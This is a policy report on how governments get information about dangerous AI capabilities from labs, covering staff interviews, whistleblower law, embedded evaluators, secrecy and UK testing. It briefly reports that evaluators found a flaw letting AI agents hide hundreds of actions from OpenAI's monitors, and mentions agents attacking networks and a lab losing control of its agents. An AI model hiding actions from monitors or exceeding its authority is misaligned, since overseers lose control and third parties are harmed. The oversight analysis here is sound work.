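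Staff may also disagree with their managers. In a hypothetical case from Wasil and colleagues, a lab's safety team asks for AI research to slow down, but the leadership refuses because a less careful rival might catch up. Some employees see a threat to national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a real report, commissioned by the US government, that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading labs. Officials have therefore obtained staff opinion at least once, though they can't tell from a general finding of concern which model to examine.

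### The proposal for regular interviews

Wasil and colleagues want an agency such as CISA or the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, for example monthly. The interviewers would ask about dangerous abilities, the pace of research, the company's safety plans, and its safety culture, including how staff think about risk and whether they can raise problems.

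Regularly scheduled meetings have two advantages over emergency ones. An official who asks the same questions each month can notice when the answers change. Researchers can also mention a half-formed worry without first deciding whether it is serious enough to justify calling the government.

The idea of questioning researchers comes from nuclear safety and aviation, where inspectors already interview staff. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities, reviews documents and asks employees about their attitudes to safety, their understanding of risks, and how their organization communicates and allocates resources. US nuclear regulations also let inspectors consult workers privately, but officials have no comparable right at AI labs.

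Some lab staff will talk to academic researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, including several current and several former research scientists at frontier companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers explained how they would protect anonymity and obtained consent, then asked whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would decide what to deploy, and what limits regulators might set. These questions were mostly about the field as a whole, whereas an official would want to know about a particular unreleased model, which a confidentiality agreement is much more likely to cover.

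Wasil and colleagues don't explain how the government would protect the answers. Removing names may not be enough, because if only four people have seen a test result and an agency asks the company about it the next morning, managers can guess who talked. Interviewing many people on a fixed schedule would help, since being interviewed wouldn't make anyone look suspicious. The agency could also seek the same information through a formal request before acting on it, though in an emergency it may not have time.

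Interviews have other weaknesses:

- A company that knows the questions can coach its staff. Some preparation is legitimate, since a witness should separate what she knows from what she guesses, but staff may also learn which subjects to avoid.
- Researchers may fear for their jobs, or for the value of their shares, even if nobody has threatened them.
- If the company chooses the participants, it may send the most confident ones. If researchers volunteer, officials may hear mainly from the most worried. A random choice among everyone who worked on the model would avoid both problems, but officials would need a staff list from the company.

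Interviews are most useful for finding out what to check. If a researcher mentions an unexpected hacking result, officials learn that it exists and have a reason to request the test logs or the model.

Some of this information could reach officials without an interview. xAI's safety framework provides for surveying employees about important future developments, including gains in capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no such provision in the other companies' frameworks. An agency could ask a lab for anonymized survey results, but it could not ask the respondents follow-up questions.

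### Meetings with company staff

Officials usually reach researchers through their company. In June 2026 Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily about Fable 5, although the government's order had cut off the company's foreign employees from the model. Such meetings are quick to arrange, and because the company has consented, staff need not worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements.

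Company lawyers may attend such meetings or prepare the staff beforehand. They can stop a researcher from presenting speculation as fact or revealing a customer's data. But they represent the company, and a junior researcher is unlikely to contradict management in front of them. Officials could ask to speak with technical staff alone for part of the meeting. The lab would be within its rights to refuse, but officials might reasonably question its reasons.

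Members of Congress also hear from experts in closed-door briefings, such as the one the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in September 2026. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he can criticize the labs without risking his job. He presumably knows much less about their unreleased models than current employees do, but those employees would normally need the company's permission to discuss confidential work.

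### Whistleblowers

An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger can go to the government without permission. In 2024, current and former lab employees signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. It also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

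*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that US protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although some public-sector protections may apply when the government buys AI from a private company.

California's SB 53 goes further than ordinary whistleblower law. A lab may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The lab also may not use a contract to prevent such a disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to show that the lab broke the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

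The weakness is that SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a dangerous ability while training a model might not have that responsibility. General whistleblower law could still protect the engineer, but mainly for reporting a violation of the law, and building a model with a dangerous ability may not break any law.

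The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect workers who tell federal agencies or Congress about a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Existing trade-secret law is narrower, protecting someone who confidentially gives an official a trade secret only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

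Companies can also make their own promises. xAI says its employees can report noncompliance anonymously inside the company and can warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That wording fits an AI agent that is attacking a hospital, but it fits less well when a researcher expects the next model to become dangerous in six months.

Even a well-protected employee has to reach somebody who understands the warning. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding staff trained in AI emergencies to an existing government hotline, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or CISA's incident-reporting service, or creating a new one. Warnings can otherwise be delayed, as in the Australian case, where OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach waited almost 36 hours in an ordinary inbox.

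Whistleblowing is best suited to cases where managers conceal a danger. It's a poor source of routine information, because most people will risk their careers only if they are already fairly sure that something is wrong.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. These experts could ask a researcher about a strange result the day it appeared.

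OpenAI had already let in two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, for their six-day review of the Hugging Face attack. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They reviewed the system as it had existed up to 21 July, a period that includes the days of the attack.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

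The later arrangements differ greatly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, compares the terms of those agreements with Altman's promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* summarizes a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's arrangement.

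| | Summer pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI's November agreements | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; Apollo sends six people for four months | Six METR researchers |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work, with limits on whom evaluators may talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks |
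| Access to systems | Code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | Selected models, data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment | Company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Varies; OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | METR's own assessments; Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories |

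Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what the two companies promised. Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements as a start but notes that they are short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and that none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and says it will expand the work.

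Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible way to avoid treating a stray remark as a finding. But an outsider can't independently establish a researcher's doubts about the next model, and OpenAI may not want to confirm them. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

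Staff also have reason to be careful. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, the firings may discourage staff from talking even if OpenAI had good reason to fire the three.

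The companies legitimately worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Evaluators' commercial ties to the labs are another problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The later addition of METR partly answers this objection, but Anthropic still chose METR and agreed the terms with it.

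Anthropic compares its system to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for the government and METR doesn't. Wasil and colleagues propose something closer to the banking model, in which government auditors would attend company meetings, see security-relevant information and regularly interview staff. These auditors could take a warning straight to officials, whereas METR's assessments are mainly meant to inform the company and the public. But researchers might speak less freely to a government auditor for that reason, especially if their employer was in a dispute with the administration.

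### Bringing researchers into government

Officials who want a researcher's continuing help can try to hire her. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for Law and AI, examines how the government could do this in a crisis. It finds that most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that permanently employing hundreds of them at competitive salaries would be too expensive.

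The study identifies three promising ways to hire them, each with a serious limitation:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow an expert and share the cost with the expert's employer. It excludes for-profit companies, so an agency could use it for a university scientist but not for a researcher at OpenAI.
- An expert or consultant appointment is open to people from private companies, but they may not do work that regular agency employees already do.
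- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal federal hiring, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share costs. The expert might have to accept a large pay cut.

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. If an emergency began on 1 March and an agency started both processes that day, the researcher might join between June and September but not see the most sensitive material until September or well into the next year.

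Only US citizens can obtain the clearances that crisis work will often require, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts living in America. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants or discourage them from applying. Stock options and other equity create conflicts of interest, but few people will want to sell a stake in a fast-growing lab for a few months of public service. Labs may also resist lending staff, because they too need their best people during a crisis.

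LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps of experts who would already have clearances and train together. The government could call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those military reservists get. It could also keep experts on retainer through contracts signed in advance. Both would get the slow paperwork done before the emergency, but neither would get a clearance for a researcher who isn't a citizen.

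For many purposes, officials can question a researcher without hiring her. She doesn't need a security clearance to describe her own unclassified work, because a clearance controls what the government may tell her. An interview could therefore take place the same day. Officials need to hire her if they want her to study classified intelligence, direct government staff or work full time on the response.

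### The removal of Collin Burns

An expert can get through much of this and still lose the job, as Collin Burns did after the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to direct CAISI. He had dealt with the kind of financial conflict that LawAI describes by giving up his equity in Anthropic, his former employer.

Accounts of what followed differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started on Monday and that the White House forced him out on Thursday over his work for Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that he was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose someone else, and gives no reason for the decision. A department official thanked him for his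 willingness to serve.

It was reasonable to worry about Burns's impartiality. CAISI tests Anthropic's models and its rivals', and Anthropic was in court against the government at the time. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes it. Burns might have had to step aside from decisions about Anthropic, the lab whose new model worried officials most that month. But an agency can manage such a conflict by giving those decisions to a deputy. Also, almost anyone who has recently built frontier models will have worked for one of the few companies that CAISI tests.

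His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not say why. It also reports that the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new program for coordinating reports of software flaws. A researcher who left a lab for this office would be giving up equity for a job that might last only days and carry limited influence.

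### What the law can require of a researcher

A researcher who declines both an interview and a job may still have to testify. Congress, a grand jury, officials using the Defense Production Act and the parties to a lawsuit can all compel testimony. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state calls the company's loss of control of its agents, so the state's lawyers may eventually question OpenAI staff under oath. That would probably take months, and in the meantime OpenAI's lawyers will have another reason to discourage informal conversations.

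A researcher under subpoena must describe what she saw, wrote and did, unless a privilege applies, such as the one against self-incrimination. A confidentiality agreement with her employer generally doesn't excuse her from testifying, although a court can limit who sees the testimony. She may not have to give opinions. In federal civil cases, for example, a judge may excuse an expert whom neither side has hired from giving a professional opinion that doesn't concern the specific events in dispute.

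A subpoena cannot make a researcher advise the government on what to do next, test a model or repair a safeguard. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour except as punishment for a crime, though courts have recognized narrow exceptions for duties such as jury service and conscription. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts but expressly excludes contracts of employment. Officials might be able to order a lab to provide a service, and the lab could assign its researchers to the work, but any of them could resign.

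## Why do labs withhold information, and which safeguards answer their reasons?

Labs have good reasons to limit who sees their information, but few of those reasons justify warning officials late. Labs worry about harm to the business, such as losing trade secrets or being sued, and about what officials might do with the information.

### Trade secrets

A lab's training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and the law stops protecting a trade secret once it becomes public, so one leak by an official could destroy an asset that took years to build.

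Federal law gives some protection to information that labs share. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts confidential commercial information. A lab can also ask for a nondisclosure agreement that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. The June executive order calls for such terms when labs share covered frontier models.

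These protections have gaps. A company cannot sue for damages under the Trade Secrets Act, so it depends on the Justice Department to prosecute a fellow government official. The Act's wording covers current employees, so it may not apply to an official who leaves for a rival lab and reveals secrets there. The freedom-of-information exemption keeps records from the public, but agencies can share them with each other and with Congress. A nondisclosure agreement could fill some of these gaps if the lab and the agency signed it before the emergency.

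No public evidence shows that an official passed a lab's secrets to a rival in 2026. Labs also trust competitors when business requires it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX's AI business, which makes the rival model Grok. Much of what officials need first is not a trade secret. For example, a lab can say that its agent entered a hospital's network without revealing how it trained the agent.

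### Theft from the government's own systems

A spy who breaks into an agency that tests every lab's models could get every lab's secrets at once, which is why the Congressional Research Service worries about pooling model details in federal systems. In a similar breach in January 2024, hackers entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, though CISA found no evidence that they copied any.

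The information may not be safe at the lab either. CSET has warned that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced US models, and that securing even some models against such capable attackers could take years. Still, each extra copy gives attackers another target. Testers can avoid making a copy by working on the lab's own machines, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. CSET also says that privacy-enhancing technologies now let outsiders examine a model without exposing the company's intellectual property.

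This works less well for classified tests. The NSA can't use a lab's ordinary computers to run questions based on secret intelligence, because staff might see them. Unless the lab and the agency have prepared a secure facility in advance, either the lab has to hand over a copy of the model or the agency has to give up some secrecy.

### Lawsuits, customers and shareholders

A frank account of what went wrong can help anyone who sues the lab. If the lab gives officials its lawyers' confidential investigation, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question would let private litigants obtain it too. Insurance may not cover the lab's losses. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry may lack the expertise and capacity to cover the company for a catastrophic AI incident.

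A lab can reduce this legal risk by reporting the facts and keeping its lawyers' analysis to itself. Congress could go further by barring plaintiffs from using incident reports as evidence, while still letting them demand the underlying logs. The relief the task force recommended in November probably does not help a lab whose own agent caused the harm. But silence is also legally risky, because a victim who is not warned cannot limit the damage, and the lab may have to pay for it.

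Labs also have to consider the confidentiality of customers, who give AI models source code, unpublished accounts and medical records. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications providers from voluntarily giving officials the contents of customers' messages, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether a chatbot always counts as such a provider. A lab can often remove customers' data from what it sends, or withhold that data until it receives a court order. Few of the incidents disclosed in 2026 raise this concern, because most happened during the labs' own tests, whose logs should contain little customer data.

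Securities law became a concern for Anthropic in 2026. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. It issued the notice under a rule that permits only brief announcements of a planned offering. Companies at this stage have lawyers check their public statements, because regulators may treat publicity about the business as an illegal attempt to sell shares early. On 12 June the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and Anthropic had to explain itself publicly despite that risk.

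Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the filing is 400 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports more than 90 pages of risk factors. In it, Anthropic mentions the recent cybersecurity incidents and warns that it may not discover a model's emergent capabilities until after deployment. Securities law does lead to disclosure, but the information reached investors months after the events.

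In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, a blunter warning to the NSA could become evidence that the company had misled its shareholders, which would give its lawyers a reason to keep briefings bland.

None of this prevents a lab from privately warning officials. The main rule against selective disclosure concerns tips to investors and market professionals, and federal law forbids officials to trade on what they learn. A listed company must normally announce a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but the attorney general can delay the announcement for national security reasons. Commercial pressure would remain, because investors may still punish a lab for being slower than its rivals, even if it had good safety reasons, as SAN's *Going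 public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes.

### Results that may be wrong

The first test of a new ability is often unreliable. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the grading software may have counted a failed attack as a success. If the lab reports the result too soon, officials might warn banks about a danger that doesn't exist or order a model offline. Anthropic's experience with the June export order gives labs some reason to fear this.

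But a first test can also understate a danger. If a lab waits for certainty, it may find that the model is more capable than it thought, and officials will have lost weeks they could have used to prepare.

A provisional notice that states what the lab has seen, how confident it is and when it will know more answers most of the objection that early findings may be wrong. An honest estimate that turns out to be wrong is not a crime, since the law on false statements punishes only knowing falsehoods. OpenAI's Jason Kwon came to a similar view after the Medicare breach. Officials may still treat a provisional result as final, and a lab that has seen this happen once will probably wait longer the next time.

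### Retaliation

Political backlash is the best-evidenced of the labs' fears about the government's conduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". TuttoTech lists forms this might take, including investigations, stricter enforcement than rivals face, and worse treatment in public contracts and staff visas.

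A federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Defense officials were also openly hostile during the June talks over the export controls. Fortune (2026) quotes a post saying that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". The Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

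There is also evidence on the other side. An appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in the parallel case, and Commerce withdrew its June order after 18 days. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report, notes that companies routinely warn investors about policy changes and that the FTC is investigating the whole industry. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them alone would do little harm, but the company warns that officials' views could also influence its commercial customers and partners.

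The Pentagon dispute was about military use, and there is no public evidence that officials punished a lab for privately warning them about a dangerous ability. In the closest case, the task force publicly rebuked Anthropic after the company reported its model's visa applications.

Courts can undo retaliation, but the August ruling came six months after the designation. A lab could object sooner if it could cite a written rule barring officials from holding a good-faith report against it in decisions about contracts, visas or licences. The rule would not stop informal retaliation, such as hostile posts or unreturned phone calls.

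### Political use and favours to rivals

Political officials could publicize a bad test result to hurt a company they dislike, or hide one to help a company they favour. AI was already a campaign issue in 2026, so an alarming result shortly before an election would have been politically useful. TuttoTech reports that by August nearly 8 percent of video campaign advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1 percent a year earlier.

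Testers can make it harder for political officials to alter technical findings by recording them before those officials see them. If the lab and the congressional intelligence committees, which include members of both parties, also receive copies, they can detect later changes. CAISI's closeness to the White House makes such a record more important, but there is no public evidence that anyone there has altered a result.

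A lab may also fear that officials will favour a competitor, for instance because they used to work there or hope to later. Even a briefing without technical details can reveal when the lab plans to release its next model. Ethics rules on investments and former employers help with this, and a log of everyone who saw the material would too. But strict rules can deprive the government of people who understand the briefing, such as Collin Burns.

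The evidence of favouritism in 2026 is more about access to officials than about leaks. For example, the White House previewed its testing framework for the largest developers.

### Offensive use of a defensive disclosure

The NSA protects US systems and also breaks into foreign ones. If a lab shows the agency a new hacking ability so that the agency can warn banks, the NSA may also use that ability in its own attacks. Foreign customers might then stop trusting the lab. The agency might also keep a software flaw secret to exploit it, which would leave everyone who uses the software exposed.

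There is no public evidence that the NSA has attacked anyone with Mythos or with a model it received for testing. That is weak reassurance, because such an operation would be secret.

The White House order requires terms that cover "use" as well as confidentiality, so a lab could insist that testers use its model only for evaluation. A lab can also report a software flaw to the software's maintainers when it tells the government, which shortens the time in which anyone can exploit the flaw. Since 2017 agencies have had a published process for deciding whether to disclose flaws they know about, but it was written for individual flaws, not for a model that can find thousands. A lab cannot check whether an agency keeps its promises, though the congressional intelligence committees could if they chose to ask.

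### Classification

If officials classify what their tests reveal about a model, the lab's researchers may be unable to discuss it with colleagues. Staff who are foreign citizens would lose access first. Under the June executive order, agencies share the results of the NSA's classified tests with developers "as appropriate".

The government ordinarily cannot classify a company's own research, because the usual classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. But two other laws can apply to private work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies have a patent application kept secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials treat nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private. If a model produced a workable nuclear weapon design in a test, the lab's log of that test might therefore be secret from the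 start.

There is no public evidence that officials classified a lab's own research in 2026. A lab can still ask officials to state in writing, before a test, what they will classify, and to give its engineers an unclassified summary. Such a summary may be impossible if the repair itself would reveal the secret.

### The cryptography dispute of 1977–1981

In the 1970s, the NSA came into conflict with university scientists over secrecy when the scientists began to publish work on cryptography, a field the agency had largely had to itself. The NSA feared that their papers would help foreign governments protect their messages or attack American codes.

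In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The NSF had looked for such a directive covering research two years earlier and found none. It agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for comment but refused to accept objections that came without reasons. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claim.

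That summer an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the symposium went ahead, although some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give them legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that the employee had written on his own initiative.

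The secrecy orders were more serious. In April 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device. The notice gave no reason for the order and no indication of how long it would last. Inventors in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler and went to the press. They heard that the Army was responsible, but Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order.

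The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October. The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, said that his reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler and that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security".

Inman then opened a public discussion. In January 1979 he proposed that any restriction on publishing should cover only a small core of information, that the government should bear the burden of proof, that a court should review the restriction, and that anyone who lost money should be compensated promptly. These safeguards went well beyond existing practice. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and that inventors had filed about one compensation claim for every thousand orders. The Justice Department had advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional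 where they restrained scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas, though it thought a narrower system of review might be lawful.

In August 1980 the dispute moved to research funding. The NSA objected to openly publishing work that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had asked the NSF to fund, and suggested that they discuss NSA funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman but required him to hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT, Rivest's university, considered this unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as other experts. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau saw the episode as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government restraint.

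By then a study group of the American Council on Education was looking for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so it had to assume as a working hypothesis that some publications could do harm. By mid-September 1980, its public members still had not received the Justice Department's opinion.

The group rejected compulsory review and recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could still publish regardless of the committee's view. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from its applications, and that a voluntary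 system might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, found a problem in two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The experiment suggests that researchers will cooperate with an agency that gives reasons, works quickly and leaves the final decision to them. It did not settle whether the government could have forced them to submit their papers. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes further conflicts over review before publication and contact with foreign visitors.

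Labs could reasonably ask for the same treatment, including written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to someone outside the agency. But their situation differs in important ways. The professors wanted to publish work that the NSA wanted kept quiet, whereas labs often want to withhold information that officials are seeking. A sixty-day wait might be tolerable for a paper, but an AI agent inside a hospital's network can do damage within hours. Labs also have product revenue to protect, which the professors did not.

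Wallerstein himself doubted that the voluntary system would transfer easily. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the field. Inman claimed that none of the ideas published by then was new to the government. AI labs, by contrast, usually know more than the officials who question them. A capability emergency also resembles the blockbuster that the NSA feared, which the voluntary system had apparently not faced by 1982.

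### What secrecy costs the public

Confidentiality can hide negligence as well as inventions. If a lab tests a dangerous agent on a badly isolated network, the test log will show both its methods and its carelessness. Much of the risk falls on people outside the lab. If a catastrophe costs more than the lab and its insurers can pay, the victims, who had no chance to judge the risk beforehand, bear the rest.

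CSET wants labs to publish how they assess and reduce risks, with enough evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions, and to say who has access to capabilities such as hacking. CNAS wants a plan for requiring labs to share information in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate. Neither proposal requires a lab to publish its model weights or a working attack.

Labs can argue that staff will write less down if every mistake becomes public. This is a fair objection to immediate publication, but a much weaker one to a confidential report to an agency. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's long silence in the wiki case.

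Claims that disclosure would do terrible harm also need checking, whoever makes them. The House committee describes an episode from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge received a sealed document that was meant to prove the gravest damage. A *Washington Post* reporter recognized the text and found it in a published volume of Senate hearings. Labs are similarly tempted to exaggerate, and officials can't test their claims unless someone independent sees the material.

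### Which reasons justify waiting?

A lab that is uncertain about a result can reasonably take a few more days to finish a full report. If there is a risk of theft, it can reasonably hold back model weights or a working attack until the agency can receive them safely. It may also reasonably withhold the model until the NSA agrees to limits on offensive use. In all of these cases, the lab can still tell officials immediately that there is a problem.

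The need to protect trade secrets, customers' data and lawyers' advice doesn't justify refusing to share, because a lab can remove what officials don't need and limit who reads the rest. Concerns about political misuse, favours to rivals and classification don't justify refusal either, but they do call for written terms and a record of who saw what. The evidence from 2026 suggests that fear of retaliation can also be handled with safeguards. A lab in an open dispute with one department can send its warning to several offices at once, so that no single office can suppress it.

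Embarrassment, a falling share price, liability for harm already done and the hope that nobody will notice do not justify delay or restricted handling. Liability is an especially weak reason if the agent is still active and the victim could stop it.

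## How do governments outside the United States get informed?

Other governments learn about dangerous AI abilities and incidents when a lab agrees to tell them, when a law requires it to, or when US officials pass the information on. The United Kingdom relies on agreements and the European Union on law. Most other countries depend on what labs or US officials choose to share. China's government has a great deal of power over the country's own labs, but its officials may lack the expertise to use it well.

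### The United Kingdom

UK AISI tests major developers' models under voluntary agreements, usually before release. It cannot compel labs to provide models, but it has more to offer them than most agencies do. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models.

In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the institute published its own test results. Its staff had built a simulated corporate network and designed a 32-step attack on it. They estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and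 the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

British officials therefore had an independent measurement, with its limits stated, while many US officials were relying on Anthropic's briefings. In May the institute was also able to test a newer version that Anthropic had supplied to its partners. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, this version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. A government that had tested Mythos only in April would have underestimated the capabilities of the version some companies were using a month later.

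British intelligence could presumably try Mythos itself rather than rely on a written summary. Axios reported in April that the NSA's UK counterparts said they had access to the model through UK AISI. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. What the intelligence services did with the model is not publicly known. A lab that gives civilian testers access to its model may also be giving access to an intelligence agency, so it has good reason to ask for written limits on who may use the model and for what.

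This access is not guaranteed. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of its models. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model.

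Politico and Bloomberg then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Politico's sources were anonymous, though one was a senior administration official. The request might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not publicly said so. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, so it had not lost access to every American model.

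US officials had a reasonable case for seeing a possible cyberweapon before a foreign government did. But UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget, and making it wait could delay a warning that Washington needed. The two agencies could test at the same time, as they did with the safeguards on Fable 5.

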